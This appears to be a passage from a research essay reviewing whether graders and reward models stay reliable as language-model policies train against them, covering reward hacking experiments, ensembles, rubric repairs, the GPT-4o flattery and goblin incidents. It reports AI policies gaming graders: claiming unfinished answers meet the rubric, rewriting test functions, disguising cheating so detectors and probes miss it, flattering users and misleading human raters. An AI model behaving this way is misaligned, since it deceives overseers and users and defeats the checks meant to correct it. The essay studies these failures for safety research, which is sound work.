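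So people can identify these features consistently when they know what to look for. The audit didn't test whether they would notice the features unprompted, or mind them. Someone might well find self-praise at the end of one answer slightly annoying and move on, without guessing that most of the policy's answers now end that way.

Wang and colleagues point out that a single answer may read well, and that the shortcut shows only when somebody compares answers from early in training with later ones. They say this about automatic monitoring, but it applies just as well to people. They built an AI agent to make the comparison. It read the training logs, which contained the prompts, answers, rubrics and total scores but not the separate bonus. It sampled answers from across the run, guessed what was changing, counted how often the suspected habit appeared, and then searched more closely around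 the step where the habit started to become more common.

The agent detected reward hacking in all six runs. Its estimate of when the hacking began was an average of 20 steps from the reference, and within seven steps in four runs. It did worst on the rigid layout, which spread gradually. There it estimated step 383, while the reference was 301. Two simpler monitors looked at a few answers from each of 16 steps without comparing steps, and each missed the hacking in three of the six runs. Access to the scores as well didn't reduce the misses.

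The agent costs about five cents per run, far less than human readers. But every run in the test contained reward hacking, so the test could not measure false alarms. The agent's explanations were also unreliable. In the health run with a bonus for particular words, it blamed the growing length of the answers, even though the evidence it listed included the rewarded phrase.

People have noticed such drift in real training too. In February 2026, Anthropic saw that a model in training, Claude Mythos Preview, was writing notes to "the reviewer" on tasks that mentioned no reviewer, and was adding excessive disclaimers to earn a reward meant for honesty. The company discarded three days of training and changed the environments. But when automated monitors flagged some environments as flawed, human reviewers dismissed the warnings as false alarms, which left those environments in training longer.

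## Do fresh human labels or sturdier graders close the gap?

Developers can reply that the failures described so far come from poor practice. Perhaps the grader learned from an older model's outputs, its scores went unchecked, or its rubric was careless. Some remedies collect new human judgments during training, and others use only more computation.

### Labels from the start of training only

In one of their 2017 experiments, Christiano and colleagues collected all the comparisons at the beginning, instead of throughout training, and trained the policy against the resulting reward model. The policies did poorly, and some behaved bizarrely. In the video game Pong, some learned to avoid losing points but not to win any, so a rally could go on forever.

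A program supplied the comparisons for this test, using the game's real score, so careless raters can't have caused the failure. The researchers think the policy had moved away from the behavior in the labeled clips. A beginner at Pong mostly misses the ball. A reward model can learn from clips of beginners that returning the ball is better than missing it, but those clips probably contain few examples of winning a point. Once the policy returns every ball, the reward model has little basis for telling good play from bad. Christiano and colleagues concluded that human feedback has to continue while the policy learns.

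Ye and Benton (2026), in *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, give an approximate formula for the effect of drift. Take several attempts at one prompt. Let G be how far the grader's score for an attempt lies above or below the group's average, and E the same for an expert's score. After a small training step against the grader,

change in the expert's average score ≈ η × average of (E × G)

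where η is the size of the step. In this invented example, the grader gives the same four scores early and late in training:

| Attempt | Grader (G) | Expert early on (E) | Expert later (E) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | +2 | +3 | −2 |
| 2 | +1 | +1 | +1 |
| 3 | −1 | −2 | −1 |
| 4 | −2 | −2 | +2 |
| Average of E × G | | +3.25 | −1.5 |

Training against the grader also raises the expert's score early on, but later it makes the outputs worse. Fresh labels help if they keep the average positive for the policy's current outputs. The formula is only a rough guide, since in some of Ye and Benton's runs the expert's score fell while the correlation was still positive.

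### Stopping to ask an expert

Ye and Benton built a training procedure around such updates. They trained Qwen3-8B to write 1,000-word stories and Claude Haiku 4.5 to plan experiments in AI alignment research. Each was graded by a model of equal strength. Stronger Claude models, rather than people, served as the experts who supplied better judgments. They wrote a detailed critique of an output and then scored it.

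The policy trains against the grader for a few hundred steps, then pauses while the expert critiques new outputs from the current policy and the grader learns to reproduce those critiques. Training then resumes. For comparison, Ye and Benton also had the expert score every output. Training this way took roughly 100,000 outputs and raised the expert's rating by 39 points for stories and 18 for plans. They calculated how much of that gain each method that relied less on the expert recovered.

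| Method | Expert-graded outputs, as a share of grading everything | Gain recovered, stories | Gain recovered, plans |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Grader with its original instructions | None for teaching the grader | 8% | 39% |
| New rubric for the grader after each stop | 1/50 (stories), 1/30 (plans) | 35% | 35% |
| Retrained grader, small batches of critiques | 1/20 (stories), 1/10 (plans) | 80% | 100% |
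| Retrained grader, large batches (stories) | 1/3 | 100% | |

Retraining the grader on fresh critiques closed most or all of the gap. Rewriting the grader's rubric narrowed the gap for stories, though nearly all the gain came in the first round. For plans, the new rubrics did no better than the original instructions.

The critiques mattered more than the scores. When Ye and Benton trained a reward model on the expert's scores alone, with as much data as in their largest setting, quality began to fall within 200 steps of every update. A grader that learned from critiques without scores did as well as one that learned from both. In the rubric experiments, choosing outputs at random, as Christiano proposed for counterfactual oversight, worked at least as well as choosing the ones the grader found hardest.

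Ye and Benton also found over-optimization difficult to reverse, so a developer has to stop optimizing before quality falls. In the rubric experiments, each check for a decline used about 100 expert verdicts.

Even when trained on the expert's own scores, the policies collapsed into a narrow range of outputs if training went on too long, and the researchers chose by hand when to stop. An expert who scores outputs one at a time may not notice that they are becoming alike.

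### How many verdicts would people have to supply?

Ye and Benton's smallest schedule for stories used 3,000 critiques before training and 1,500 at each update, 500 steps apart. The largest used 20,000 and then 10,000. To turn these figures into human work, suppose that:

- a person's critiques would teach the grader as much as Claude's did
- the run has two updates
- reading 1,000 words takes four minutes, and reading them and writing a critique takes ten

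| What people do | Outputs read | Hours of work |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Critique every output | 100,000 | 16,700 |
| Read every output without writing anything | 100,000 | 6,700 |
| Critique large batches | 40,000 | 6,700 |
| Critique small batches | 6,000 | 1,000 |
| Read a random 1% without writing anything | 1,000 | 67 |

Ten people working 40-hour weeks could write the small batches of critiques in two and a half weeks. The large batches, which recovered the whole gain for stories, would take as long as reading everything the policy wrote. Human critiques are probably less consistent than Claude's, so the real numbers could be higher. Claude's scores for the same story also typically varied by four or five points out of 100.

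The people who write the critiques also see the outputs. In the small schedule, they would read 3,000 policy outputs during training, which would give them a 95% chance of seeing a defect that appeared in one output in 1,000 at that stage. Reading the random 1% would give a 63% chance for a fifteenth of the work, but it would produce no training data for the grader.

The number of critiques a longer run needs depends on how quickly the policy keeps changing. With 1,500 critiques every 500 steps, a run of 20,000 steps would need about 61,500. Christiano and colleagues instead halved their labeling rate each time the length of training doubled, so each doubling added the same number of labels. If that worked for stories, the same run would need about 11,000 critiques. Ye and Benton didn't test a run this long.

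Short judgments are much cheaper than critiques. Christiano and colleagues estimated that 5,000 comparisons of video clips took about five hours and would cost $36 at the US minimum wage, compared with $25 for computing. A critique of a story takes ten minutes, about 150 times as long as one of those comparisons.

### Updating the grader without asking anyone

Krishna and Sahoo (2024), in *Solving the Inverse Alignment Problem for Efficient RLHF*, tried to get more out of existing human labels. They paused training, compared the policy's current answers with about 75,000 labeled pairs from a public dataset, and refitted the reward model on the 2,000 pairs most similar in style. They did this twice with a small policy based on GPT-2. Gemini 1.5 Pro preferred the resulting policy's answers 53–59% of the time over those of a policy whose reward model had learned from 2,000 random pairs, and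 41–55% of the time over those of a policy whose reward model had used all 75,000 pairs.

Reusing old labeled pairs reduces the number of new labels needed, but the old pairs can help only with behavior that some earlier model already showed. They may not cover a new trick the policy learns.

*Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (Huang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) uses no further verdicts. Its reward model receives the policy's internal activations (the numbers a neural network computes while processing text) as well as the answers. After each training step, the system takes the answers that the reward model scored highest and lowest for each prompt, treats them as the winner and loser of a comparison, and retrains a small part of the reward model on these pairs. This adds little computation.

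On AlpacaEval 2, an automatic chat benchmark, an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 policy won 30.2% of its comparisons when it trained against a frozen reward model and 38.2% when it trained against an updated one. For summaries of Reddit posts, a different policy's win rate rose from 75.3% to 81.6%. The reward model's accuracy on a test set of preference pairs rose from 72.3% to 78.6%.

These are real gains, but the reward model is training on its own scores. If it overestimates the answer it scores highest for a prompt, the update will push that answer's score further above the others. Huang and colleagues found that the policy moved further from its starting point than with the frozen reward model, and they read this as progress because the final benchmark results were better. The rising reward curves they present come from the reward models themselves, so the curves can't show whether the gap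 closed or whether an independent rating would have started to fall later.

### Several reward models at once

An older remedy is to train several reward models and distrust an output when they disagree about it. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, fitted five reward models to the same comparisons, each with a different random starting point and order of data. They combined the five scores in three ways: the mean, the lowest score, and the mean minus a penalty for disagreement,

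score = mean − λ × variance

where λ sets the size of the penalty. Suppose all five models give an ordinary letter of condolence 6, while a repetitive letter gets 5, 6, 6, 6 and 12 because one model badly overrates it. The repetitive letter's mean is 7, so it wins on the mean. Its lowest score is 5, so it loses on that rule. The variance is 6.4, and with λ at 0.5 the penalized score is 3.8, so it loses there too.

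Coste and colleagues measured answer quality with a larger reward model fitted to human preferences, in place of human raters. They compared ways of combining scores from several smaller reward models. When they picked the best of up to 12,500 answers, quality did not fall under either of two cautious rules. Averaging the scores failed when they reversed a quarter of the training labels to imitate disagreement among raters. In reinforcement learning, the cautious rules reduced the fall in quality but did not prevent it. Adding a small KL penalty to these rules prevented it, with no notable loss of quality. A single reward model needed a penalty 20 times as large, which did reduce quality.

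An ensemble needs more computing but no new human judgment, and it works only when the models make different mistakes. If each of five models independently has a 10% chance of overrating an output, all five will overrate it once in 100,000 times. But all five can learn the same bias from the raters, such as a preference for length, and then they will overrate the same outputs. Judging by its title, a study cited in *Rubric Dropout* found that ensembles reduce reward hacking but don't eliminate it.

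### Changing the rubric while the policy trains

*Rubric Dropout* tested hiding part of the rubric after its policy's reference score peaked and then declined. At each training step, the system removes a random 30% or 50% of the criteria. All attempts at a prompt are graded on the same remaining criteria, so they stay comparable. The method still uses one judge call per answer and adds no human judgment.

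Randomly dropping criteria is meant to make narrow advantages unreliable. If an answer is ahead of its group by w points on a criterion and the system drops each criterion with probability f, that criterion adds f(1 − f)w² to the variance of the answer's lead. Suppose one answer leads by one point on a single criterion and another leads by 0.2 points on each of five. If f is 0.5, the variances are 0.25 and 0.05. A trick that satisfies one criterion therefore earns a much noisier reward than a broadly better answer. The researchers offer this as intuition, not as an established mechanism.

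They trained policies with eight billion parameters for 600 steps and had a stronger AI judge score them on questions from a different source.

| Training questions | Criteria hidden | Best reference score | Average reference score, steps 400–600 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Medical | None | 31.2 | 28.2 |
| Medical | About 30% | 30.9 | 29.2 |
| Medical | About 50% | 31.5 | 30.1 |
| Science | None | 67.5 | 50.4 |
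| Science | About 30% | 69.4 | 56.8 |
| Science | About 50% | 69.8 | 57.4 |

Hiding criteria barely changed the peak, but it made the later decline smaller. In science, the reference score fell 21.5 points from its peak with the full rubric and 16.4 points with half the criteria hidden, so about three-quarters of the fall remained. The difference persisted when training ran longer, which suggests that the method narrows the gap rather than just delaying it. Hiding 60% of the criteria made the medical policy slightly worse than hiding none.

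Rubrics often repeat a requirement, which weakens the effect of dropping criteria at random. If three criteria all reward clear organization, dropping each independently with probability one half removes all three only 12.5% of the time. Dropping similar criteria together removes the requirement half the time, and this version did better in both subjects and at every model size.

### Repairing the rubric before training

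Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Armor*, search for a rubric's loopholes before a policy can exploit them. One language model writes a rubric, and another writes a bad answer that satisfies every criterion. For example, an answer can say correctly that Paris is the capital of France, add that Paris is in Asia, and still get full marks from a rubric that checks only the capital. A separate judge confirms that the fault is real and serious. Another model then revises the rubric, and the system accepts the revision only if the bad answer now loses marks and a reviewing model approves. The process repeats for up to seven rounds.

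On nine sets of answer pairs with a known better answer, the repaired rubrics picked the better one 77.1% of the time, compared with 70.1% for rubrics that a model wrote in one go. Most of the gain depended on the attacking model writing actual bad answers, since accuracy was only 71.7% when it just described possible faults. The repaired rubrics were hardly longer than the originals, so the improvement came from better criteria.

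Yang and colleagues then trained three policies on rubrics for 2,000 prompts. The repaired rubrics gave the best result on 13 of 15 measures, although some margins were small. The seven-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 policy's win rate on AlpacaEval 2, adjusted for answer length, was 28.9% before training, 30.2% after training on the unrepaired rubrics and 33.6% after training on the repaired ones. The adjustment makes padding a less likely explanation for the gain.

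No person takes part in this process. The repairs can cover only faults that the attacking model generates and the quality judge detects, and Yang and colleagues warn that the judge's errors can end up in the rubric. They compared the policies after training and did not track a separate rating during it. Their results show better policies, but they don't establish whether the gap closed or would have opened in a longer run.

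### Giving no credit for claims

Sometimes the rubric is adequate and the judge applies it badly. In *OPD Before RL* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2026), a policy learned to get high marks by claiming that its answers deserved them. On a task that asked for a derivation in statistical physics, the policy left out the derivation but stated that it was complete, that the text was at least 7,000 words long and that the answer met the rubric. The AI judge gave the answer full marks.

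By step 600, a search for such phrases flagged 75.2% of the policy's answers to science questions. The researchers had the same judge regrade the flagged answers, this time telling it to give no credit for claims of correctness alone and to quote the text that met each criterion. The policy's average score fell from 0.830 to 0.404. Nearly all of the drop came from the regrading, and an automatic check of the judge's quotations lowered the score by only another 0.02.

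The judge could detect the missing derivation, as a person reading the answer probably could have, but it did so only after someone had described the trick to it. The new human judgment was a few sentences of instruction, added after the policy had learned the habit. The researchers used these instructions to regrade saved answers, not to train a policy, so the experiment measures the gap but doesn't test whether stricter grading closes it.

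There is reason to expect another trick would appear. When Lyu and colleagues blocked one kind of empty mathematics answer, their policy began producing a different kind almost as quickly. In a separate run, Wang and colleagues saw a policy learn to write outlines that told the reader to "provide a quantitative example" without providing one. Regrading for this fault cut the average score from 0.677 to 0.362.

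Changing how the policy was trained before reinforcement learning did more to prevent the problem. Both of these policies had first imitated finished answers by a stronger model that could see the rubric. In a parallel experiment, the policy instead wrote its own answers and learned to match the stronger model's prediction for each next word. After reinforcement learning, the search flagged only 1.7% of its answers, and regrading lowered its score from 0.894 to 0.889. This approach uses more computing but no new human verdicts.

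### A separate detector

A developer can also leave the grader unchanged and add a second system that only detects and penalizes reward hacking. Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) tested this in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, using a four-billion-parameter policy on programming problems. The policy could earn full reward by rewriting the function that ran the tests instead of solving the problem. They tried two detectors, each with ten training runs. One was a strong language model that read the answers and was given a general description of reward hacking that didn't mention this loophole. The other was a probe, a small classifier that reads the policy's internal activations.

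With either detector, most runs still ended in reward hacking. The policy learned to make its cheating look legitimate. Among the cheating answers, the share with an explanation after the code rose from 5% without the language-model detector to 29% with it, and the share that printed labeled test results rose from 5% to 21%. The detector missed cheats with either feature more often. The policy trained against the probe first used cheats that the probe already missed, and later changed its internal activations so that the probe stopped recognizing its cheating.

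Wong and colleagues then simulated detectors by taking the correct verdict and flipping it at random 10%, 30% or 50% of the time. The simulated detectors with 70% and 90% accuracy matched or outperformed the real ones, even though the real ones were at least as accurate before training. A policy can't learn to exploit random mistakes. With the 90% detector, cheating scored about 0.8 points on average, compared with about 1.25 for an honest attempt.

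More capable judges lost less of their accuracy during training. Similarly, a stronger grader reduced exploitation in Mahmoud and colleagues' experiments. Letting a judge reason before giving its verdict helped one model and hurt another. Detectors that intervened more often or with larger penalties suppressed more cheating, but policies also learned to evade them more often.

The probe worked much better when it learned from this kind of cheating. The researchers trained a new probe on answers from three earlier runs without a detector. When they repeated those runs with the probe in place, the policy never started cheating. The probe also suppressed cheating in seven new runs, but in those the policy's activations shifted away from what it could recognize. Wong and colleagues also used their findings to build better detectors for two other tasks, one in which the policy flattered patients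 by agreeing with their mistaken diagnoses and one in which it invented biographical facts. Some of these detectors brought reward hacking down to its rate before training.

No one judges outputs while these detectors run. But the best probe for the programming task depended on earlier examples of the cheat, and the researchers had to know what the policy was doing in order to label those examples.

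## What have people noticed that graders had rewarded?

Someone has to notice cheating before researchers can label examples of it for a detector. A grader normally returns only a score, but a person who reads an output can also notice something nobody asked about, then stop the run or change the criteria.

Suppose a rater gives 3 out of 10 to a condolence letter that apologizes a dozen times. She says the last four letters did the same and asks the developer to pause the run and look at the rubric. A reward model might also correctly give the letter a 3, but nobody would hear about the other four letters, and the run would continue.

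### People who can only score

Human raters are in the same position as a grader if the developer collects only their scores. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) describes an OpenAI project that trained a model to continue book passages in a positive, happy tone. A coding error flipped the sign of the reward, so the model got the highest reward for the continuations that labelers would like least. A flipped reward would usually produce gibberish, but the error also flipped the sign of the KL penalty, so the text stayed fluent. The labelers' instructions told them to rate sexually explicit text very low, and the model soon wrote nothing else, even when the passage was innocent. The researchers were asleep during the run and found out after it had finished.

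They suggest giving every labeler something like the Andon cord in Toyota's factories, which lets any worker stop the production line. This would help only if labelers were reading the current policy's outputs, as they did in many of the project's runs. The labelers' low ratings were correct, but because the sign was flipped, the policy was trained to write more of what they had rated low.

The project later had labelers choose the best of four continuations instead of rating each one. This makes that kind of failure even harder to notice, because if all four continuations are obscene, the labels show only which one is least bad.

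### What else a grader can return

A developer can ask an AI judge for a comment as well as a score. The 2019 researchers proposed this for human labelers, who often disagreed about which of several flawed summaries was best. Labelers who disagree about a summary's worst problem may still agree that each has named a real one. A judge can also use a comment to report a fault that the rubric leaves out, but the comment has no effect unless someone reads it. At ten seconds per comment, one person would need about 710 hours to read the comments from a run of 256,000 episodes.

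A warning sign reduces how many outputs people need to read. *Avalon-M1* (2026) describes training a model on tasks that involve tools. Every one to three days, the developers audited between 10,000 and 100,000 attempts from 147 training environments. They looked for large groups of attempts with exactly the same score, which usually meant that the model had found one fixed answer that always earned some reward. They also reconstructed the finished work from the three highest-scoring attempts in each environment, where overestimated scores are concentrated, and checked what it did. This came to at most 441 attempts per audit.

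In *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), the grader compares a group of attempts, sets the reward to zero for any that it confirms as reward hacking, and recalculates the group's average. Confirmed hacks stayed below 2% of attempts throughout training, but this figure excludes any hacks that the grader didn't recognize. The developers also audited attempts separately because the policy might find shortcuts that their earlier checks had missed.

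People notice other habits, like those in the CHERRL experiments, only when they compare many outputs. In the summarization part of the 2019 project, labelers preferred the policy's summaries to the reference summaries 96% of the time for Reddit posts and 84% for news articles. The labelers' instructions hadn't mentioned copying, but when the researchers counted how much of the text was new, they found that the policy copied whole sentences from the source 71% of the time for Reddit posts and 98% for news.

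An AI system can make such comparisons, as the CHERRL monitoring agent did. *SearchArt* (2026) argues that no fixed set of rules can list every way of hacking a reward, because the policy's behavior keeps changing. Its developers gave an automated auditor a file of criteria and known failures and added newly found tricks to the file after each experiment.

### Flattery in GPT-4o

OpenAI has published accounts of two habits that its training rewarded and that reached ChatGPT's users. Both came to light because people complained, so these cases can't show how often graders fail. Nobody can count the habits that went unnoticed, and there is no incident to report when a grader gives a bad habit a low score and the habit disappears.

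On April 25, 2025, OpenAI finished rolling out an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. In *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a New York Times investigation, Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) report that when someone mockingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, ChatGPT replied that it had potential.

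The update combined several changes, including a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately. The company believes that together they weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting the flattery. If so, that signal had been working as defenders of graders expect.

OpenAI hasn't published the weights of its reward signals, but invented numbers show how two changes that are harmless separately can do damage together. Suppose a frank reply scores 2 points above a flattering one on the primary signal and 3 points below it on the thumbs signal. The first change adds the thumbs signal with a weight of 0.3 and cuts the primary signal's weight from 1 to 0.7. The second change halves the frank reply's lead on the primary signal. The frank reply still wins by 0.5 points after the first change alone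 and by 1 point after the second alone, but with both changes the flattering reply wins by 0.2.

| Changes made | Primary signal | Thumbs signal | Frank reply's total lead |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Neither | 1.0 × 2 | None | +2.0 |
| Thumbs signal only | 0.7 × 2 | 0.3 × (−3) | +0.5 |
| Second change only | 1.0 × 1 | None | +1.0 |
| Both | 0.7 × 1 | 0.3 × (−3) | −0.2 |

Only the last row rewards flattery, so a developer who tests each change by itself won't see the problem.

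The thumbs signal was itself human judgment, and users often gave favorable ratings to replies that flattered them. OpenAI also gave the update to a small number of users in an A/B test, which compares versions of a product on real customers, and they seemed to like it. Four employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that users preferred this version's replies and were more likely to return to it daily.

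This contradicts the first premise of the case for graders, that people who saw a perverse output would judge it bad. Whether they would depends on who they are. *Sycophancy and the art of the model* (Lambert, 2025) quotes John Schulman, who worked on the 2022 study of overoptimization and thinks flattery probably results when the same person writes the prompt and judges the answer. Someone with no stake in the cereal cafe would have found it easier to fault the reply.

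In its first, shorter account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much emphasis on short-term feedback. A user may enjoy one supportive reply and still be worse off after a month of them. A click records only the first reaction, so even a grader that predicted every click perfectly would have had the same flaw.

The fourth premise, that the grader stays accurate while the policy trains against it, may also have failed. Lambert infers that OpenAI trained a reward model to predict the clicks and that the policy over-optimized against it. OpenAI's accounts don't discuss this.

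### Noticing without acting

Before the launch, some of OpenAI's expert testers said during vibe checks that the model's behavior "felt" slightly off. The company's tests of the model's behavior looked good, but none of the tests it used to approve releases measured flattery. OpenAI launched the model despite the testers' concerns and later called this the wrong decision.

The two accounts differ on how specific the warning was. OpenAI says its testers did not explicitly flag flattery in hands-on testing, and that some worried more about tone and style. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone found the model too eager to validate users and, according to three employees, set up a chat channel to discuss the problem. If that is right, people at OpenAI saw the model's outputs and identified the flattery, and the company released the model anyway.

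Lambert thinks this is a natural mistake for researchers, who spend their careers improving measurable scores. He estimates that OpenAI had hundreds of signals to check before release, and many of them had improved. A tester's unease is hard to weigh against so many numbers. OpenAI has since said that it will block a launch over a model's behavior based on qualitative judgments, even when A/B tests look good, and that it will add tests for flattery to its release process.

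Users complained as soon as the model was public, and OpenAI responded within days. By Sunday, April 27, it could see that something was wrong. It changed the model's system prompt that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday.

The restored version was also too flattering, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries. They point to a post by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, who said that "the last couple of" updates had made the chatbot sycophantic. OpenAI had described the restored version as more balanced, and it may have been more balanced than the version it replaced. In March, Altman and other executives had begun to receive strange emails from people who said that ChatGPT understood them as nobody ever had. OpenAI was monitoring conversations for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation, but was not yet searching them for signs of psychological distress.

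### Goblins

The second habit was much less serious and much harder to see. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces how its models came to mention goblins, gremlins and other creatures in their metaphors. After GPT-5.1 launched in November 2025, users complained that the model was oddly overfamiliar, and OpenAI began checking for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had noticed a few mentions of goblins asked colleagues to include them in the check. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the launch and use of "gremlin" by 52%, which didn't look especially alarming at the time.

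Users and staff noticed a bigger increase in goblin mentions with GPT-5.4 a few months later. This time OpenAI found that the mentions were concentrated among users of the "Nerdy" personality, which told the model to be playful and to undercut pretension. Nerdy responses made up 2.5% of all ChatGPT responses but contained 66.7% of the goblin mentions, about 78 times as many per response as in the rest of ChatGPT.

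OpenAI then used Codex, its AI coding agent, to compare training outputs that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with outputs for the same task that did not. The reward signal designed to encourage the Nerdy personality stood out. It tended to score the outputs with either word higher in 76.2% of the datasets in the audit.

A person reading one of these outputs would probably have accepted it. OpenAI says that a single "little goblin" could be "harmless, even charming", and the Nerdy instructions asked for playful metaphors. No single output was perverse, so the first premise doesn't apply. The third premise, that the grader learns people's standard, may have failed slightly. Someone comparing two nerdy answers might not care whether one mentions a goblin, but the reward signal fairly consistently scored the one that did higher.

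Scoring outputs one at a time can't express the complaint that people eventually had, which was about frequency. Let s be the share of outputs with a goblin and b the bonus that each of them earns. The bonus raises the policy's average score by

b × s

If b is positive, the score is highest when every output has a goblin, and if b is negative, it is highest when none does. No value of b makes an occasional goblin the best policy. A KL penalty can keep the share somewhere in between, but only by limiting all change, including changes the developer wants. Replacing the grader with human raters who scored each output separately would not have fixed this.

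Random review wouldn't have helped much either, unless the reviewers pooled their results. Suppose one response in 1,000 mentioned a goblin before the 175% rise and 2.75 in 1,000 did afterward. Someone who read 100 random responses from each version would have a 10% chance of seeing any goblin in the first batch and a 24% chance in the second, so most reviewers would see none.

A program that counts words in a million responses would find about 1,000 uses of "goblin" before and 2,750 after. OpenAI's check counted that word because a person had suggested it. A program could instead list every word whose use had risen sharply, but a person or a model would still have to decide which increases mattered. OpenAI later found that raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons were also tics, but that most mentions of frogs were legitimate.

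### How the goblins spread

OpenAI applied the Nerdy reward only to outputs written with the Nerdy instructions, but goblins also became more common in outputs written without those instructions. During training, mentions of goblins rose by nearly the same proportion in both groups. For example, if they tripled from 2% to 6% of Nerdy outputs, they might also have tripled from 0.02% to 0.06% of the others.

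None of the five premises covers this, because the case for graders concerns outputs that a grader scores, and here a reward for one kind of output changed another kind that it was never applied to. OpenAI attributes this to a loop in which the reward makes the creature words more common, some of the model's outputs become examples for later models to imitate, and the next model starts out with the habit. A search of GPT-5.5's training examples found many with goblins and gremlins.

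Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, studied this kind of spread in two small language models. They trained each model under one fixed set of instructions to imitate answers that always included the word "goblin", then measured how often the word appeared under other instructions. They did the same for flattery, concise reasoning and reward hacking, using 15 sets of instructions and training 120 models in all. A habit tended to spread further when the training instructions put the model in an internal state close to its default one. The goblin habit spread widely when learned under "You are a helpful assistant", but did not spread when learned under some other instructions.

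Zhao and colleagues found that earlier training strongly affected whether a model's goblin habit stayed tied to the instructions it was trained under. When a model learned the habit only under special instructions, its goblin rate was 63.5 percentage points higher under those instructions than the average under others. When it had first learned the habit with no instructions, the difference after the second round of training was 4.8 points. This fits OpenAI's loop, in which goblins got into the ordinary training examples and later training could reinforce them everywhere. But these models learned by imitating data in which every answer had a goblin, which is a much stronger influence than a slightly higher score.

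OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward signal and filtered creature words out of its training data. People had noticed the goblin habit in November, but GPT-5.5 started training before anyone found the cause, and staff immediately noticed the goblins when they tested it in Codex. As a stopgap, the company added an instruction. The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious* reproduces the instruction, which begins "Never talk about goblins, gremlins, raccoons, trolls, ogres, pigeons" and makes an exception for cases where the creature is clearly relevant.

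### Searching for problems nobody has named

Researchers can partly automate the search for misbehavior they haven't seen before. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes a method that takes real conversations with an older model, deletes the last reply and has the new model write another. An automated system searches these replies for unfamiliar kinds of misbehavior. The researchers then write a grader for each new kind and use it to estimate how common the behavior will be after release.

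In a retrospective test, the search would have caught a fault in GPT-5.1 that OpenAI calls calculator hacking, in which the model used its web browser as a calculator while acting as though it had run a web search. A user who saw only the answer would have had little reason to object. The system could also examine the model's written reasoning, so in this case it had more information than most human viewers.

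In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues calculated how rare a problem their search could find. They assumed it would catch any new misbehavior that appeared at least ten times in about 700,000 conversations. A behavior that occurs in 0.00286% of conversations would appear about 20 times on average, with at most a 0.5% chance of appearing fewer than ten times. The arithmetic is sound, but the assumption is based on the calculator case, a fairly common behavior, and Williams and colleagues call the evidence limited.

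OpenAI's search of real GPT-5.4 conversations from March 12 to 26, 2026, found no new kind of misbehavior, although goblin mentions had jumped with that model. The search covered only misaligned behavior, such as deceiving the user. The study tracked 20 categories, none of which covers verbal tics. Two of them, reinforcing delusions and encouraging emotional dependence, are close to the harms people feared from the flattering GPT-4o. OpenAI says the method could measure any property of a model's replies, so a developer could include tics if someone thought of them.

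Even when the method found a problem, it could misjudge how common the problem was. It predicted 1.7 cases of calculator hacking per 100,000 GPT-5.4 replies, but the real rate was 35.2. Williams and colleagues attribute most of the error to differences between the simulation and the live system.

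## Are people better viewers than the graders built from their judgments?

Replacing human viewers with a grader loses something only if the viewers would have judged better. A person reading all of GPT-5.1's answers would probably have missed its calculator hacking. People can also misjudge what they can plainly see.

OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) describes a simulated robot trained to grasp objects using raters' comparisons of video clips. The robot learned to put its hand between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to be grasping it. Raters approved of these clips, and the reward model accurately learned their preference. Having people rate every clip would not have helped, because the raters themselves were misled. OpenAI fixed the problem by adding thick white lines to the scene, which helped raters judge depth.

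### Wrong answers that readers believed

Raters who can see everything may still lack the time to check it. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether training against a grader, as in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), makes wrong answers harder for people to spot. The study used policies with seven billion parameters and two tasks with known answers. In the reading task, the policy chose between two answers to a question about a passage of roughly 5,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) and argued for its choice. In the programming task, a program counted as correct if it passed all of the problem's tests, 34 on average.

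For the reading task, one reward model learned from people's verdicts on answers and arguments of this kind, and another learned from votes on Chatbot Arena. There was too little human data to train a reward model for programming. In a pilot study, people checking a program wrote two or three simple tests, so the researchers used a grader that gave full marks to any program that passed the two easiest tests. Its verdicts correlated with people's verdicts almost as strongly (0.59) as one person's did with another's (0.63). True correctness correlated with people's verdicts at only 0.49.

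The readers were 35 freelancers, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, and ten computer science or electronic engineering students who knew Python. The freelancers could see the passage and had three minutes per answer. The ten students had ten minutes per program and could run their own tests on it. Both groups earned more for correct verdicts, and neither group knew whether an output came from before or after training.

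| Task and grader | Rise in approval (points) | Readers' verdicts that were wrong | Wrong outputs that readers approved |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reading, reward model for this task | 6.0 | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, Chatbot Arena reward model | 9.4 | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two easiest tests | 14.3 | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The last column covers only questions that the policy got wrong both before and after training. Approval rose in all three set-ups, but correctness barely changed. After training against the first reward model, readers were wrong more than half the time, which is worse than chance. They were no less careful than before. They still used the full three minutes on the reading task, and they spent slightly longer on the trained policy's programs and wrote slightly more tests for them.

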